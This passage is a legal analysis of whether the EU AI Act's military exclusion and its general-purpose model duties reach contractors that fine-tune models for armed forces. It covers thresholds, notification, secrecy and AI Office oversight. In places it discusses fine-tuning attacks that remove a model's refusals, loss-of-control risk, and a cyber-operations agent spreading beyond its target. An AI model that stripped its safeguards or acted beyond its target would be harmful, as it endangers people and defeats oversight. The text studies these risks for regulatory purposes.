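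In *B.K.* (C-742/19), the Court of Justice of the EU (2021) considered the guard duty of a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, who wanted pay for time spent on call in barracks. According to Agence Europe's *Court specifies cases in which the Working Time Directive does not apply*, the Court refused to exclude members of the armed forces from the Working Time Directive "in their entirety and permanently", and held that coverage depends on the activity. The directive does not cover initial training, operational drills, military operations in the strict sense, or duties for which its rules would inevitably harm actual operations, but it may cover routine guard duty.

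*B.K.* offers a method more than a rule for this question, because it concerned a state as employer and the rights of its workers. It counts against the view that everything military lies outside Union law, and is consistent with the exclusion blocking some measures but not others. For example, a contractor could evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before delivery without hindering any operation, whereas reporting an incident during an operation could reveal where troops were and what had gone wrong.

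*InsTiimi* (C-615/10), decided in 2012, concerned a turntable for electromagnetic measurements that the Finnish armed forces had bought without the tendering that EU law normally required. The turntable had much the same uses in civilian industry. The Court held that such equipment is exempt from the tendering rules only if its characteristics show that it was specially designed and developed for military purposes, including through substantial modification. The buyer's intention to put it to military use is not enough.

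That test differs from the one in Article 2(3), under which an ordinary office program could qualify without any modification if someone supplied it exclusively for defence. *InsTiimi* matters only if a contractor falls back on the Treaties to protect a model. A fine-tune above the one-third threshold would then be useful evidence of substantial modification, so the fact that makes the contractor a provider also strengthens its claim that the model is military equipment. But Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, which have plenty of civilian uses. A military chat assistant that writes ordinary reports as well as the original model did would struggle to meet the *InsTiimi* test. A model that had lost most of its other abilities might meet it, but would probably fall outside Chapter V anyway.

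### Exclusive, mixed and later civilian use

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion even for systems. Under recital 24, a supplier that offers a system for both defence and civilian purposes is fully in scope and must make the system comply with the Act. A ministry can still use that system for defence without coming under the Act, because the "in so far" wording separates one use from another.

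A supplier can't make a product exclusively military just by labelling it that way. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose depends on all of the provider's materials, including contracts, advertising and technical documents. A clause that rules out high-risk uses has no effect if the rest of the presentation promotes them. The draft concerns high-risk systems, but the same approach would make sense for the military exclusion. Under that approach, a company could hardly rely on the words "for defence use only" if its brochure showed police using the product at a football match.

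Police work is the most likely to cause problems, because the European Commission treats law enforcement and public security as civilian purposes and considers the EU agencies Europol and Frontex covered by the Act. The Act therefore applies to a gendarmerie, a police force with military status, when it investigates burglaries but not when it fights in a war. The Court of Justice distinguishes threats to national security from ordinary crime and disorder by their nature and seriousness. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a supplier can apply this distinction in advance, when it places a system on the market. ECNL similarly argues that developers will not build separate systems for a drugs investigation and a bomb threat. It cites the Pegasus spyware, nominally a national security product, which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement.

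Humanitarian work is another borderline case. Recital 24 places it outside the exclusion, but the Treaty on European Union includes humanitarian and rescue tasks among those for which the Union may use military means. An army that uses its AI logistics assistant to plan flood relief may therefore bring the assistant within the Act, at least for that use.

Civilian use can begin after delivery, as when a ministry lends a system designed for military logistics to a civil protection agency. Recital 24 then makes the agency responsible for ensuring that the system complies with the Act, unless it already does, and the Commission expects the agency to check this before using it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, quoted in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), emphasises that even brief civilian use is enough to bring the system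 under the Act.

The table applies these rules to a system and to the general-purpose model inside it. The system column follows recital 24. The other two columns are inferences and assume someone has supplied the model commercially along with the system.

| Use | The system | The model, if the exclusion covers models | The model, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence only | Outside the Act | Outside | Inside |
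| Supplied for defence and policing | Inside, except for the defence use | Inside | Inside |
| Supplied for defence, later used by a civilian agency | Inside for the civilian use | Unclear who would have the duties | Inside from the start |
| Supplied for civilian use, later used by an army | Inside, except for the defence use | Inside | Inside |

The choice of reading affects only models supplied exclusively for defence, including those that later reach a civilian agency. It does not affect the original provider of a model on general sale, because that provider has not supplied the model exclusively for defence. The same is probably true when that provider makes a military edition itself. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the edition is the same model as the one on public sale, so its purposes are mixed.

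If the exclusion covers models, later civilian use becomes a problem. Recital 24 makes "the entity using the AI system" responsible for compliance, but the duties in Chapter V belong to providers, and a civil protection agency cannot write technical documentation for a training run it never saw. Besliu also quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who objects that regulators who become involved at this stage can no longer fully examine how developers collected data and trained models. If the Act covers models from the start, the contractor will already have produced the documentation when the agency needs it.

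### Which reading is stronger

Very few commentators discuss models separately from systems. For example, *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic paper, places military AI outside the Act on the grounds that the Act excludes systems designed exclusively for military use. Besliu describes a "sweeping military exemption", also in reference to systems. These accounts are accurate enough for a targeting program, but they don't show that their writers considered the model inside it.

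Other commentators expect the Act to affect defence despite the exclusion. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) makes this point briefly and does not single out models. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns defence officials that exemptions will not insulate them from civilian rules that shape the whole market. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by the compliance software company Modulos, comes closest to addressing whether the exclusion covers models. It states that duties for general-purpose AI "fall separately on the model provider", but it is discussing mixed-purpose products, where nobody would expect the exclusion to apply.

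For a company that sells a model, the reading based on the wording is stronger. It explains why Article 2 names models in some exclusions and not in others, and it keeps the open-source exemption in Chapter V meaningful. It also fits the Court's practice of interpreting security exceptions to EU law strictly, as Vogiatzoglou describes. Armed forces that train and use their own model have a good argument for exclusion under the first part of Article 2(3), even though the second part does not mention models. The middle reading combines these results and is probably the best reading of the article as a whole. A contractor that supplies a defence derivative therefore cannot safely assume that an exclusively military purpose frees it from Chapter V.

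The Court may well decide otherwise. The main argument depends on a missing word, which the drafters may plausibly have left out by mistake. Nobody has tested how far the first part of the exclusion protects a contractor doing a state's work on its behalf, and judges might be reluctant to let a civilian regulator examine part of a weapon. The European Commission's published discussion of the exclusion gives little help, because it appears in guidelines on prohibited practices, which concern systems. The Commission could settle its own enforcement policy with a paragraph in the Guidelines on general-purpose models. A judgment may take longer, because a contractor would probably have to refuse a request from the AI Office and then challenge the fine, and neither the contractor nor its customer is likely to want the model discussed in open court.

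## The duties of a defence modifier, worked through six cases

The duties on systemic risk don't apply to most defence derivatives, because the fine-tune is too small, nobody supplies it commercially, or the only buyer is outside the Union. These reasons have little to do with defence. The military purpose starts to matter when a contractor heavily retrains a model with systemic risk and sells the result to a ministry in the Union. On the stronger reading of Article 2(3), that contractor has all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, and the first of them can fall due before training begins.

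### Documentation limited to the modification

In Section 3.2.1 of the Guidelines, the European Commission applies the limit in recital 109 to every duty in Article 53, so a modifier has to cover only its own changes and data. A contractor that trained a model on army manuals and defence news sites would summarise those sources and leave the earlier web crawl to the original provider. A contractor established outside the Union must also appoint a representative in the Union before supplying the model.

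The recital gives the example of a modifier adding information to the "already existing technical documentation". This assumes the documentation exists and the modifier can get it. The original provider owes one set of documentation to the AI Office and another to companies that build the model into systems, but owes neither to a modifier as such. If the original is an open-source model without systemic risk, its provider may not have had to write either set.

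The modifier can't use the open-source exemption itself. The exemption applies only if anyone can freely obtain the model and its weights are public, and a derivative supplied to one ministry meets neither condition. An open-source licence normally lets a contractor keep its own version closed, but the contractor then has to document its own training, even if nobody documented the original model's training.

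### Full Article 55 duties for a partial change

Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but section 3.2.2, which applies Article 55 to large modifiers of models with systemic risk, contains no similar limit. The contractor therefore has to describe only its own part of the training but evaluate the whole model.

The difference is justified because a document can describe a change on its own, but a test can only examine the whole modified model. The model's response to a request for help with a cyberattack, for example, depends on all of its weights. Since the modifier has the modified model, the modifier should test it.

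The two sets of duties fit less well when it comes to what the modifier knows. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator would want to know what the pre-training data contained and which dangerous abilities the original provider had already tested for. Neither recital 109 nor Section 3.2.2 entitles the modifier to this information. A contractor that licenses a closed model can ask for a contract term that gives it the test results, but one that downloads open weights may have nobody to ask.

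The Commission's reading seems better than one that treats recital 109 as a limit on Article 55 too. The recital does refer to the obligations of model providers in general, and limiting Article 55 would avoid the mismatch, since the contractor would assess only the risk its own training had added. But the recital's example concerns documents and data sources, and the added risk is hard to measure without the original assessment. A contractor can still save some work, because Section 2.2 requires measures to be proportionate. It could repeat the original provider's tests on the new model and do its deeper work in the fields its own data covered.

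Two of the Article 55 duties depend on the customer's cooperation. The contractor must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, but the most important copy may be in the ministry's data centre. It must also track and report serious incidents. The AI Office counts theft of the weights as a serious incident, along with any malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to events such as a person's death. A model that misreads a photograph, so that a strike hits the wrong house, has malfunctioned, whereas a strike that kills its intended target would presumably not be a malfunction. Often only the ministry will know about a malfunction, so the contractor can't track and report incidents properly unless the sales contract obliges the ministry to pass on such information.

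### Notification within two weeks

A modifier has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the modification's compute passes one third of the original model's, or earlier if it becomes known that it will.

Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a contractor plans to add 2.5 × 10^25 over 90 days. At a steady pace, the run passes the threshold of one third of the original compute on about day 60. Notifying on day 74, two weeks later, would be far too late, because the contractor knew from its own plan that the run would pass the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large run starts and to notify if they can reasonably foresee that they will reach the threshold. A signed contract that specifies the run probably makes this foreseeable, though a bid probably doesn't, so the two-week notification period may end before training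 starts.

The Commission says in Section 2.3.2 that a notification may be due before training is complete. This is in tension with Article 2(8), which excludes development work before a model is placed on the market, but a contractor that relied on Article 2(8) and did not notify would be taking a considerable risk.

The notification can be short. It should give the compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission's list of what to include isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention the customer, the purpose or the training data. Even so, a figure of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP from a known arms manufacturer would reveal roughly how large the programme was.

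If a provider fails to notify the Commission, its other duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate the model without a notification and fine the provider.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can contest the classification in the notification itself, in two ways. It bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

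The provider can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools. A defence contractor might show that narrow training had damaged the model's general abilities, or that newer models had overtaken it, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A contractor that retrains a two-year-old model could have a reasonable case on the second ground. The case would be weaker for a model with a total of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, since the Commission also considers how far the total exceeds 10^25. A sales presentation to the ministry that described the model as state of the art could also weaken it.

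Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. It could argue, with some merit, that only the military uses the model. A model on one closed network has very few users and nobody downstream, so its risks can hardly spread at scale in the way the definition of systemic risk requires.

The argument probably still fails. Article 52(2) refers to the model's own "specific characteristics", whereas the customer's identity is a term of the contract. The Commission also accepts no safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason for release, because the underlying risk remains, and keeping a model on an isolated network with vetted users is such a safeguard. If someone steals the weights, or the ministry later shares them, the model can do the same harm elsewhere. The contractor can still count the isolation towards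 the mitigation that Article 55 requires.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its views. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, not retroactively. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. For example, a contractor released from the duties because its model had become poor at general tasks would have to notify again if it restored the model's general abilities by retraining. The Commission could still later designate the model on other grounds.

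### The six cases

The table rests on three assumptions: the modified model is still general-purpose, the original provider has placed the original model on the Union market, and a small fine-tune does not change the model significantly. Every result is an inference from the Act and the Guidelines, because neither deals with models modified for defence.

| Case | Result under Chapter V | Test that decides it | Does it turn on the disputed reading of Article 2(3)? |
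|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ministry fine-tunes open weights in-house with 0.1% of the original compute | No duties | One-third threshold | No |
| 2. A contractor sells such a fine-tune to an EU ministry | No duties for the model | One-third threshold | No |
| 3. A contractor adds half the original compute to a model with systemic risk and sells it to an EU ministry | Probably all duties, including Article 55 | Military exclusion | **Yes** |
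| 4. The original provider makes the defence edition itself | Its existing duties extend to the edition | Who made the modification | No, if the ordinary edition is on the Union market |
| 5. A contractor makes the large modification in case 3 but sells it only outside the Union | No duties | Placing on the Union market | No |
| 6. A contractor sells the model in case 3 to a ministry and later offers it to police | All duties, including Article 55 | Exclusively military purpose | **Only for the time before the offer** |

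The ministry that works in-house is in the safest position. Its fine-tune uses about a three-hundredth of the compute that would make the ministry a provider. If the AI Office argued that the change was significant anyway, for instance because the ministry had removed the model's refusals, the ministry could reply that it had not supplied the model to anyone. It could also rely on the first part of Article 2(3), which concerns national security.

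A contractor that sells the same small fine-tune has placed it on the market, so the threshold matters more. The contractor doesn't need to know how much compute the original model took to apply it. An ordinary model normally took less than 10^25 FLOP, so a fine-tune using 0.1% of that compute takes less than 10^22 FLOP, which is below the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tune would exceed it only if the original had taken more than 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

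The contractor could still become a provider if its small fine-tune significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk, or if the contractor brought into the Union a model whose developer had excluded that market. Orrick suggests, based on the *Blue Guide*, that a licensee that sells a modified model under its own name may be responsible for it even if the modification is below the threshold. If that were a general rule, the threshold would have little purpose, because companies routinely rename their fine-tunes. The Commission cites the *Blue Guide* only for the idea that important changes can make a product new. Still, a cautious contractor can name the original model in its contract and documentation.

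The contractor that adds half the original compute meets every condition for full duties, unless the military exclusion applies. It is separate from the original provider, its added compute exceeds the one-third threshold, and it has sold a general-purpose model to a customer in the Union. If the exclusion covers only systems, the contractor has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It also has them on the middle reading, which excludes armed forces but not their suppliers. If the exclusion also covers models supplied exclusively for defence, the contractor has no duties under Chapter V.

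While the question is open, such a contractor could notify the Commission and state in the same letter that it considers the model excluded. This would reveal the model's existence, which the ministry may not accept. But it would largely remove the risk of a fine for failing to notify, and it would put the legal question to the only body other than a court that can answer it.

When the original provider makes the defence edition, the compute ratio is irrelevant, because the Commission treats the edition as a later stage of the same model. The provider has normally notified the Commission of the model already. If it had persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk, heavy military training could be a substantial change that required a new notification. The exclusion could matter only if the military edition was the only one the provider had supplied on the Union market.

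A provider that also builds its own product around the edition should check who supervises the product. The AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules for them. The rules would not apply to an exclusively military system, because Article 2(3) excludes it, but would apply if the company also sold the system to a civilian coastguard.

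A contractor that sells the heavily modified model only outside the Union avoids the duties, regardless of what the exclusion covers. The contractor should also exclude the Union market in clear terms, in case a foreign buyer brings the model in as part of a system. If the contractor later sold the model to a ministry in the Union, whether the duties apply would again be in dispute.

Once the contractor offers the model to police, the model's purpose is no longer exclusively military and all the duties apply on any reading of the exclusion. The readings differ on whether the duties applied before then. If the exclusion covered the model until the offer, the two-week notification period presumably started when the contractor decided to make the offer. The contractor would then have to produce documentation and evaluations for a training run that might have ended years earlier. If the exclusion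 never covered the model, the contractor has been in breach since the first sale.

The limitation period gives the modifier little protection. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the text of its procedural regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). For continuing conduct, the period starts only when the conduct stops. A request for information restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

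### What secrecy changes

The public training summary is the hardest duty to reconcile with secret data, because the provider must publish it. Every provider has to use the European Commission's template. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes the summary as a comprehensive overview that lists the main data collections. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that developers must list the websites from which they took the most data. None of this is sensitive for a contractor that used published field manuals. But if the data came from intercepted messages, even the name of the collection could reveal what an intelligence service can intercept, and a list of websites could show which forums it watches.

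*Article 78* of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying it to protect the information they obtain. It expressly mentions national security interests and information classified under Union or national law, and *Recital 167* repeats both. These provisions protect information only after someone has handed it over, so they help with the technical file and incident reports but not with the summary that the contractor must publish on its own website.

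Article 78(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. A contractor could use this limit to resist a request for training documents when a description would be enough.

Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Member State can go further and withhold security information altogether. A contractor could then publish a summary of the unclassified data and state that it had left out other data at a ministry's request. No EU body seems to have approved this arrangement, but it follows fairly naturally from the Treaty. The state would have to be ready to justify the refusal, since the Court of Justice interprets such exceptions strictly. Article 346 protects only the information, so the contractor would still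 have to test the model and secure the weights.

Article 346 of the Treaty protects Member States, so data from other countries is harder to withhold. An American contractor might train a model on US classified reports and sell it to the Polish ministry of defence. The United States cannot invoke Article 346. Poland could do so only on the ground that disclosure would harm its own security, which is plausible between allies but not guaranteed. It is also unclear whether "national law" in Article 78 includes the law of a country outside the Union.

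Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for intellectual property and trade secrets, but it doesn't mention national security. The Commission could presumably rely on Article 78 to leave out a military model, but a contractor would want this agreed before it notified the Commission.

### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's tool of first choice, with formal powers available when dialogue isn't enough. A formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

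The AI Office sent the first such requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have already classified their models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the Union, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

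Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described those questions in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published their training summary or answered informal questions. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so it is unclear whether any of them works mainly for armed forces.

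A defence contractor could answer the question about theft quite well, since it already runs secure facilities. It would struggle with monitoring after release, because a ministry is unlikely to let a supplier watch how officers use a model. Judging by the copyright questions, a missing summary is easy to notice, so a contractor that withholds one on security grounds should expect a letter and have the ministry's written objection ready.

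Euractiv reports that if a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if the information it has received is insufficient or if the scientific panel that advises it has issued an alert about systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the access the Commission can demand to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators did. This protects the integrity of the test when the provider is a commercial developer, but on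 a military network, unrecorded activity by an outsider is close to the definition of a security breach.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts. They must be independent of the provider, keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols, but the regulation doesn't mention security clearance. A provider can object to an expert only on the ground that the expert fails the criteria in the Act.

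These powers apply to the provider, not its customer. As a compromise, the contractor could keep a copy of the model on its own premises, without the ministry's files or connections, and let the Commission test that. This would usually satisfy the regulation, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and most tests of dangerous capabilities don't need a live headquarters network. It wouldn't work if the weights themselves were classified, since anyone with the weights can try to extract what the model has memorised. The contractor would then need the ministry to invoke Article 346 or give the evaluators security clearance.

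In urgent cases, the Commission can prohibit a provider from supplying a model for an apparent infringement, before it opens proceedings. When it plans a fine, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Documents are normally sent electronically, but the text from the Future of Life Institute allows registered post or hand delivery in exceptional circumstances where the usual methods are impossible or excessively difficult. National rules on classified documents would seem to qualify. When the Commission asks, a contractor must identify its confidential passages and explain why they are confidential. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat them as not confidential.

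However small the company, the maximum fine is at least €15 million, which could ruin a specialist firm with sales of €40 million.

### How the AI Office would learn of a defence derivative

The system relies mainly on modifiers to report themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. That capacity is modest, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they must also watch the largest commercial developers. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about that year's safety incidents.

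A company that builds a system on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In defence, that would usually be a prime contractor complaining about its own supplier. The complainant must give its name, so it would probably complain only after the relationship had broken down. A ministry could use the channel if it had built the system itself. Others can't use the Commission's general form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, because it doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55.

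Staff have a better route in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets them report a suspected breach anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors and shareholders of model providers among those who can report. Legal protection against retaliation applies only from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An engineer on a classified project has a more serious worry, prosecution for disclosing state secrets, which is separate from retaliation by an employer. The engineer could perhaps report only the compute used and the name of the original model, which would be enough for the AI Office to start asking questions.

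The original provider may be the AI Office's most useful source. A contractor can't train a closed model further with half the original compute unless its developer hands over the weights or hosts the training, so the developer will know about the project and roughly how large it is. The AI Office already has regular contact with the developers of the most advanced models and can ask them which customers have done such work. With open weights there may be no such source, and the AI Office could take years to learn of a model that a contractor trained on its own chips for a single ministry.

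## Whether the original provider must assess military fine-tuning

Most defence fine-tunes stay far below the one-third threshold, so whoever makes them usually has no duty to assess systemic risk. The original provider is then the only company the AI Act could require to consider what military fine-tuning might do to the model. It has such a duty only if the original is a model with systemic risk, because Article 53 doesn't require risk assessment.

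On the best reading, the original provider must treat military fine-tuning as one way its model could cause large-scale harm in the Union, but need not examine each army's version. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines states this expressly, but it follows from the breadth of Article 55(1)(b), and the Code supports it.

### Article 55(1)(b) and the definition of systemic risk

Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. In its FAQ, the European Commission paraphrases this duty as including the sources of those risks, which may lie in the model's development, placing on the market or use.

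The article doesn't mention fine-tuning, but "use" could cover it. Nothing limits the word to use by the provider or its customers, and the glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ("the Code") defines it as use "by the Signatory or other actors". One could object that an army running its own fine-tuned version is using a different model. That objection doesn't apply to risks from "placing on the market", which the article also covers. Releasing a model in a form that others can train creates the risk that someone will train it to do harm, even if the law treats the result as a new model.

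Article 3(65) then narrows the duty to risks specific to the most advanced models, including those with "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on, for example, public security. A military assistant that answers questions about infantry doctrine would rarely pose such a risk, because EdgeRunner AI built one from a model small enough to run on a laptop. A fine-tune that made a leading model expert at breaking into power grids could pose one, since a weaker model might not reach that level with the same training.

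In Article 3(65), "foreseeable" describes the effects, so the provider doesn't have to know which army or group will cause them. For example, a provider can reasonably foresee that somebody will use its model to attack hospitals' computers, even if it can't name the attacker.

Recital 110 supports including fine-tuning in the original provider's assessment. Its list of factors that influence systemic risk includes misuse, how a provider releases and distributes its model, and the potential to remove guardrails. Guardrails make a model refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning is a common way to remove them. Others normally do this after release, so a provider that assessed only the model as delivered would miss a factor the legislature considered important.

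### Whether smaller modifications are foreseeable

In Section 3.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission justifies placing the Article 55 duties on large modifiers by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk. Readers might infer, perhaps wrongly, that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and must therefore assess them.

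There are good reasons for this inference. If small modifications were as unforeseeable as large ones, the Commission's reason for regulating those who make large modifications would also apply to those who make small ones, yet the Commission leaves them out. Under this inference, someone would also be responsible for the systemic risk of every modified version. The Commission's wording closely resembles Article 3(65), which makes foreseeable effects part of what a provider has to assess.

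However, even if large modifications are unforeseeable, it doesn't strictly follow that all smaller ones are foreseeable. The Commission also wanted to spare the many firms that fine-tune models from a heavy burden, which is unrelated to what the original provider can predict.

The size of a modification is a poor guide to how predictable its effects are. The Joint Research Centre's outside experts knew of no reliable way to predict how far fine-tuning could change a model, and Williams and colleagues think original developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification. Those developers could still have duties, because they can prepare for common kinds of modification without predicting every case.

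A developer that publishes its model's weights can be almost certain that someone will remove the refusals, and it can examine what the model does without them. It knows much less about what an army's secret data would teach the model. The Commission's sentence concerns only the resulting change in risk. It doesn't imply that the provider doesn't know that people will modify the model or what they will try to achieve.

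Foreseeability probably declines gradually as modifications grow, because larger ones are harder for the original developer to test in advance. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A fine-tune with 0.01% of that compute takes 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which 64 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could complete in a little over two days. The developer can try many such fine-tunes itself. A fine-tune with 30% takes 3,000 times as much compute. Nobody could reasonably expect the developer to use that much on a test, although this modification is also below one third of the original training compute.

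Article 55 itself is therefore a better basis for the original provider's duty than this inference. The Commission's sentence is useful mainly as a limit on what the Commission will expect of the original provider. That limit works badly when the provider knows about a large project in advance. For example, a developer that licenses its weights to a contractor for a run using half the original compute knows that the modification is coming. The contractor would have the Article 55 duties for the result, but the developer should still consider whether the project undermines its own assessment, for example because the contractor will hold an unprotected copy of the original weights.

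### What the Code requires

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives that non-signatories choose, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

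No measure in the chapter names armed forces, but many bear on what other people do to a model after its release.

| Provision | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4 | Always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Consider as possible sources of risk the release strategy, how easily attackers can remove guardrails, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors |
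| Measures 2.2 and 3.3 | Write appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk and model how the harm could come about |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out the model's full abilities during testing, at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenario could; fine-tuning is one of the listed techniques |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test whether safeguards work under pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and consider how likely they are to weaken |
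| Measure 4.1 | Leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for safeguards that others circumvent or switch off |
| Measure 5.1 | Make safeguards robust enough for the chosen release strategy, including against fine-tuning attacks |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release; suggested methods include watching software repositories and forums and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions |
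| Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | Report to the AI Office the foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case for release, and the assumptions made about use |
| Measure 7.6 | Update that report if something materially undermines the case for release, such as a change in capabilities through further training, and normally at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market |
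| Measure 9.1 | Make it easier for downstream modifiers and others to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct channels |

The case for requiring the original provider to assess military fine-tuning is clearest when the fine-tuning removes safeguards, since the European Commission's Code names "fine-tuning attacks" in both Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3. These two provisions don't obviously cover a ministry that trains a model on its own intelligence reports, because that isn't an attack. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is more relevant there, since it must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", whoever makes them.

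The glossary adds some support. A single model may have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes", and the assessment generally covers the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Although this wording could include versions that other companies make, a provider can't evaluate weights it has never seen, so it seems more sensible to apply the glossary to the provider's own versions and to deal with everyone else's through scenarios.

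Recital (b) of the chapter is weak evidence that the original provider need not assess military fine-tuning. Under it, signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the surrounding system, other software and the computing power available when the model runs. The list omits later training, but the glossary makes lists introduced by "including" non-exhaustive, and recital (e) expressly refers to the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers in risk assessment.

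The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, on who within a company manages systemic risk. It concentrates on dividing that work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This helps a company decide who should deal with military fine-tuning, but not whether it has to. The Code, for instance, bars the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running the business activities that may create the risk, so an executive in charge of developing military products would be a poor choice for that role.

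The study's method, which interprets a rule by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, is more useful here than its subject. The ordinary meaning of Measure 2.2 settles little, because the measure requires signatories only to write "appropriate" scenarios. The surrounding text supports including fine-tuning, since a company could hardly test its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks if none of its scenarios contained one. The measure's purpose, to find and reduce systemic risk, also supports including it. A company that left out all modification by others would have difficulty defending its scenarios as appropriate.

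The provider would have more freedom over which modifiers to include, and Appendix 3.2 gives it a reason to choose weak ones, because the evaluators need to match the skill and resources of whoever the scenario involves, whether a small criminal group or a hostile army. For the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an army with 5,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could add a tenth of the original compute in about a month. Reproducing that would cost the provider far more than the two-day run on 64 chips. The provider might therefore leave the army out of its scenarios, and the AI Office would do well to look for such omissions.

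### Three kinds of military fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by an allied force under contract is the easiest kind to foresee, because the provider knows the customer and usually has a general idea of the purpose. The provider may not know what is in the data, but Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among possible tests. In these, the provider would use unclassified material in place of classified material it isn't allowed to see.

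Most allied use creates no systemic risk at Union level. A model that schedules vehicle repairs or helps plan a lawful strike on another continent won't disrupt the Union market. The risks that could qualify are mostly unintended. Someone could steal a version that no longer refuses questions about nerve agents, or an AI agent trained for cyber operations could spread beyond its target and damage European hospitals.

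Providers may also overlook the special access they give trusted customers. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused largely on standard release and less consistently on trusted access programmes. Its first priority is for providers to evaluate these programmes too. GovAI's report doesn't concern armed forces, but a defence ministry that receives a less restricted model than the public is in much the same position as a vetted laboratory.

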